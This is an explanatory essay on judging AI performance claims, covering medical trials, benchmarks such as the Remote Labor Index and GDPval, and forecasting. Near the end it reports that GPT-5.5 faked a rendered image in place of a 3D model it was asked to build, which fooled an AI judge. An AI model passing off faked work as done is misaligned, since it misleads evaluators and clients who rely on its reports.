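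The arithmetic supports Emanuel and his co-authors on one point, that a human check isn't automatically a safeguard. But the arithmetic applies only when the AI is better on the cases in question, which most buyers haven't established yet. A person may also be there to notice that the input is wrong or to take responsibility, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure either of these.

### Two trials with patients

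MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the largest randomized test of AI and radiologists sharing the work. Radiologists normally read every mammogram twice. In the AI group, software decided which mammograms needed two readings and which needed one, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main result for nearly 106,000 women.

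| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the AI group was narrowly non-inferior. The press release on ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, which the confidence interval doesn't support because the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

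The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. The benefit of the extra detection is less clear. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI. Some of the other 65 may have been slow cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many of each there were.

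MASAI is good evidence for using AI to reduce double reading. It isn't evidence for AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

The second trial tested AI advice to clinicians at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For the trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 officers and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

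Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. If its patients were sicker than average, the raw rates would make the AI look worse than it was. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool prevents treatment failures.

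It was also too small to find a modest benefit. For two equal groups, a rule of thumb is:

patients per group ≈ 16 × failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ difference²

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% requires about 11,000 patients in each group, and more when each officer treats many of them. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would require over 100,000 patients.

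In the trial, experts rated the notes of officers with AI as clearly better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but prescribing for fever and malaria didn't measurably change. The notes may have improved because the officers reasoned better, or because they copied the AI's wording. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% in part. The panel thought only 28% of the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were justified.

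The tool cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient. A clinic could reasonably keep the tool for the notes and the savings, but it couldn't yet claim that the tool makes patients healthier.

### A court and a security centre

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have also run a randomized trial, in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment's risk score in half of about 1,900 cases. The study of that trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions on cash bail, and that the score alone generally did worse than the judges. A county that had bought the tool to make bail decisions more accurate would have no measured improvement. It might still value the score for other reasons, such as giving judges a consistent summary of each defendant.

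The security centre used its automated triage system as a first filter, which cut the alerts analysts saw by 61% over six months. The reported false negative rate was 1.36%, and a buyer should ask what that is a percentage of. Suppose that 10,000 of a million alerts come from real attacks. If the system hid 1.36% of those 10,000, analysts missed 136. If instead 1.36% of the 610,000 hidden alerts came from real attacks, analysts missed about 8,300 of the 10,000, and the filter would be useless. The first reading is the usual meaning of the term and much more plausible, though missing 136 could still be too many for a bank.

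### Knowing when to switch it off

A system that passed every test can still perform worse after deployment if, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner, attackers change their methods, or the vendor replaces the underlying model. Before deployment, an organization should write down what results would make it stop using the system. Once staff depend on the system, someone will have a reason to explain away poor results.

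The share of cases flagged is the quickest thing to watch. The AI in the running example should flag 10.8% of scans. In a week with 1,000 scans, a share outside roughly 8% to 14% is very unlikely to be chance, so somebody should find out what changed.

Misses are harder to see, especially with a filter, because nobody looks at the cases it drops. Only about one in 900 of the scans the example AI leaves unflagged shows disease, so checking a few hundred at random will usually find nothing. Mixing in known positive cases is more efficient. For example, the hospital could add 50 each quarter and suspend the system if it misses 11 or more. A system that still has 90% sensitivity would fail this test by chance about 1% of the time, while one that had dropped to 75% would fail about three times out of four.

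When the vendor changes the model, the hospital should repeat the validation on past cases before switching over. This takes fairly little work the second time because the hospital already has the cases and the answers. The contract needs to require the vendor to give notice of changes and let the hospital keep the old version until the validation is finished.

### Whether to wait for a trial

Testing takes time, and people go without a better service in the meantime. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Without the AI, many patients there would see a clinical officer who has no specialist to ask. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one of Penda's officers said the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Axios' *Future of Health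 Care* reports the argument that relying on a health system that can't meet demand is the greater risk.

Trial results also become outdated quickly. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result almost five years later. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI's newer models had far surpassed by the time the results came out. If doctors had to wait for a trial as long as MASAI before using each new model, they would only ever use obsolete ones.

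The case for waiting is that plausible tools can fail. Epic's model was already in wide use when Wong and colleagues showed how little it caught. Penda's first study found fewer errors, but the randomized trial did not confirm that patients did better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to Emanuel and his co-authors that medicine's decades of work on improving quality are a reason for caution.

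A buyer can roughly estimate whether to launch immediately or run a silent trial first. If the AI is as good as its vendor says, the 50-day silent trial of 10,000 scans means ten missed diagnoses that the AI would have caught, or fewer if someone reviews the silent flags. If its sensitivity on local scans is only 60%, launching immediately means 20 extra misses over the same period. Using the higher cost of a miss from the table of arrangements, and excluding the cost of reading, immediate launch is better only if the claim has more than an 83% chance of holding up locally. Few published claims deserve that much confidence before local testing. A check on past cases delays launch by weeks, but it can greatly raise or lower the estimate of that chance.

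The same reasoning doesn't justify waiting five years. Once a system has passed a silent trial and its errors look tolerable, a hospital group can start using it in half of its clinics, chosen at random, and add the rest six months later. Half the patients get the service immediately, and comparing the two halves serves as a randomized trial.

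## Using the results in forecasts

A hospital can test an AI system on its own patients before buying it. Forecasters often use the same published studies as hospitals, but they have to estimate what AI will do in places and years that nobody has measured yet.

Forecasters may want to know what AI can do now, when it will do a whole job, or when organizations will adopt it. Microsoft's study in Science is strong evidence that MAI-DxO now solves difficult written cases better than a generalist working alone. The study is weaker evidence about when AI will do a generalist's whole job, which also includes examining patients and noticing what they don't mention. It is weaker still on adoption, which depends on price, liability, payment rules and the results of trials in daily practice.

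Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction between tests. They think tests of cognitive ability can help explain why a system fails, but to predict economic effects they would test the system on the work it will be used for.

### How far a study should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will match experts in routine use at some task within two years, and a vendor then publishes a favourable study. Vendors choose what they publish, so such a study might appear with probability 0.9 if the forecast is going to come true and 0.5 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

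(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.5)] = 44%

A favourable replication that an outside team registered in advance is much less likely to result from luck or selection than the vendor's favourable study. If the probability of a favourable replication is 0.7 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the same 30% prior rises to 75%. For a given prior, the increase depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 7 for the replication and only 1.8 for the vendor's study.

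| What the forecaster sees | Probability if AI will match experts | Probability if it won't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable vendor study | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% |
| No favourable vendor study | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Favourable registered replication | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |
| No favourable replication | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.5% |

Given these numbers, it would be more informative if vendors reported nothing than if they reported a success. Vendors have the most to gain from a good result, so if even they can't produce one, the system probably isn't ready.

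Several vendor studies together provide less evidence than the formula suggests. Treating five of them as independent would raise the estimate from 30% to 89%. But if all five used tidy teaching cases and were published because their results were favourable, the last four would probably have appeared whether or not AI was ready. A forecaster should ask how surprising each new study is, given the earlier ones.

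How much a result should change a forecast also depends on the question. A lead as large as Microsoft's might be 90 times as likely if the system is better than generalists on hard written cases than if it isn't, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 30% to 97%. The same lead might be only 1.2 times as likely if most hospitals will be using such systems routinely in two years than if they won't, which would raise the probability from 30% to 34%. Both ratios are guesses, but it would be hard to defend making the second larger than the first.

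Such guesses are more useful when made before the result arrives. A forecaster who has written down "12.5% if nobody replicates this" will find it harder to explain away a failure to replicate. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted what would follow from several hypothetical developments, so that real evaluation results would be easier to interpret later.

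### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in that time. Employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

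The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remark, separates its prediction from its advice. The prediction has held up better. By 2024, the AI in the PI-CAI study had outperformed radiologists on prostate scans, though the radiologists lacked some of their usual information. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. The advice failed because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

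Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when software takes over one of these tasks, doctors spend more time on the others. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that income, however accurate the AI was.

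Demand also grew, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. Rad AI co-founder Jeff Chang says the company's software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that frees enough time for about 11% more scans, which is less than half of the rise in caseloads.

These employment figures don't measure how much AI radiologists use, since a department could run software on every scan and still be hiring. In other fields too, AI use can be widespread without much change in employment. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarizes an international survey in which 78% of firms said they used AI, while executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. A firm can also count as "using AI" without handing over any job to it.

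Radiology may be a poor guide to jobs without its protections. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated how exposed US public companies were to AI agents from how closely their share prices moved with the agents' weekly use. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth in job postings over six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices and job postings are only indirect measures of exposure and employment, but the result is a reason not to assume that every profession will follow radiology. For a given profession, a forecaster can ask whether the law requires a person to sign the work and whether cheaper work would bring in more customers.

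Radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, so a hospital that followed Hinton's advice and stopped training them in 2016 would have begun to run short in the early 2020s, when caseloads were rising.

### Results that are already old

Radiology shows how a good test score can make AI seem closer to doing a job than it is. Published studies can also understate AI's current abilities, because they describe old models. The o1 study appeared in Science 19 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Forecasters should therefore date a result by when the model was released, not when the paper was published.

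The Remote Labor Index shows how much can change in less time than that. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it to measure whether AI agents can complete economically valuable projects from start to finish. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients, such as animating a set of earbuds or arranging a song for particular instruments. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

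| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In February, extending a straight line through the first two scores would have given a forecast of about 8% for November, and assuming a constant percentage growth rate would have given about 13%. Anyone citing the 2.5% score as evidence that AI couldn't do freelance work would have been badly out of date within 13 months.

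Some of the increase came from better testing. Brand and Burnham point out that the models in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second AI to criticize each piece of work before delivery. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what even the models of the time could do. But more time and software can't explain most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%.

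A score of 41.3% also means the AI did worse than the freelancer on nearly six in ten projects. A client who used the AI for every project would have to identify the ones where it did worse.

### Tests that look more like work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer or compiling an insurance investigator's report. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and either pick the one they prefer or call a tie.

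On GDPval, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won 50% of comparisons with professionals and tied 21%, according to Brand and Burnham. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%. Both tests compare AI with professionals on economically valuable work, but GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that mostly involve producing images, video, sound or 3D models. GDPval is therefore the better guide for forecasting what AI will do in an insurance office, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful for an animation studio.

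The Remote Labor Index and GDPval can rank models differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA is another company's version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with one another rather than with professionals.

Both tests are simpler than a real job because the brief contains or points to everything the worker needs, and no client changes their mind halfway through. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change how people work more than it eliminates their jobs. Professionals would spend more time delegating work to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

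APEX-Agents, a test that includes corporate law, adds some of the mess of real work by mixing the useful files with irrelevant ones. The best score on the test was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a best score of 75.5%, but the test has been revised, so the two figures may not be comparable.

An organization can also test AI on its own work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the grading rubric. That score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because somebody still has to find what is wrong with it. In a later round, none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its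 employees, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…* (2026). One research group's tasks are a small sample, but this kind of test bears more directly than the others on when AI will do a whole job.

### What panels of forecasters expect

Panels can consider factors that tests leave out, such as regulation and the slowness of large organizations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

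The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance that it happens by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and it becomes more likely than not only some years later.

These dates are consistent with the rapid gains on paid projects. The definition requires success in every occupation, so a single difficult occupation could delay the date by years. A law firm can't use the 2050 date to predict when AI will review leases better than its junior lawyers.

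The panel's short-term forecasts may already have been too cautious. It forecast the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index was also still about 4% at the time, so both the forecasts and the test results are now out of date.

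Applying the software figures to other professions would be risky. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. An AI that can do programming work that takes a person three hours may still fail to transcribe music that a person could transcribe in 20 minutes.

A median also leaves out how much the panel's experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on this panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. For a narrow task in the next two years, recent tests on similar paid work seem a better starting point than any panel. No test comes close to measuring what will happen to whole professions over decades, and for those forecasts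 the panel's wide range probably reflects the uncertainty better than a trend line does.

### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question about whether AI will outperform experts can be settled only if it specifies the experts, the cases, the adjudicator, the measure and the date. "Will AI outperform radiologists by 2028?" is a bad question because two people could agree on every fact in 2028 and still disagree about the answer.

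| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Experts | At least 20 radiologists who regularly read screening mammograms, with the patients' earlier images |
| Cases | Mammograms from hospitals that supplied no training data, including at least 200 cancers |
| Adjudicator | Biopsy, or two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis |
| Measure | The AI's sensitivity minus each radiologist's, at that radiologist's specificity, averaged; the whole 95% interval must be above zero |
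| Date | A study registered in advance makes its results public by December 31, 2028 |

This version would still resolve to no if nobody runs such a study, even if AI reads mammograms very well. The forecaster can account for this by estimating first the chance that a qualifying study appears, then the chance that the AI wins if one does. Also, if journals take as long as Science did with the o1 study, a question that closes in December 2028 will mostly cover models released by May 2027. Accepting preprints would shorten the lag.

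The choice of judge can decide how a forecast question resolves. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human evaluators. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model file. A question on whether GPT-5.5 would score above 10% would have resolved yes under the AI judge and no under the human evaluators.

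The measure should also leave room for improvement. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best systems can do, so a fixed test becomes less informative for forecasters as AI improves. AI passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its introduction. A forecasting question that runs for several years should therefore specify what replaces the test if its organizers retire it.

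Even professional surveys can contain badly worded questions or reporting errors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* objected that people who expected none of the three had no way to answer. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how it had reported a question that asked panellists to predict one another's answers, and the institute revised its report. The share of a panel expected to choose an answer is different from the probability that a majority will choose it. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that a majority will.

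Questions about hypothetical choices are hard to settle too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This choice vividly describes a level of ability, but no company is likely to face it, so nobody could observe which option the company would pick.

Forecasters need a separate question about adoption, preferably one they can resolve from a public record. For radiology in the US, they could ask whether, by the end of 2028, Medicare will pay for scans that no physician has read. The answer will be in the payment rules, and such payment would remove one of the main obstacles to letting AI read scans alone.
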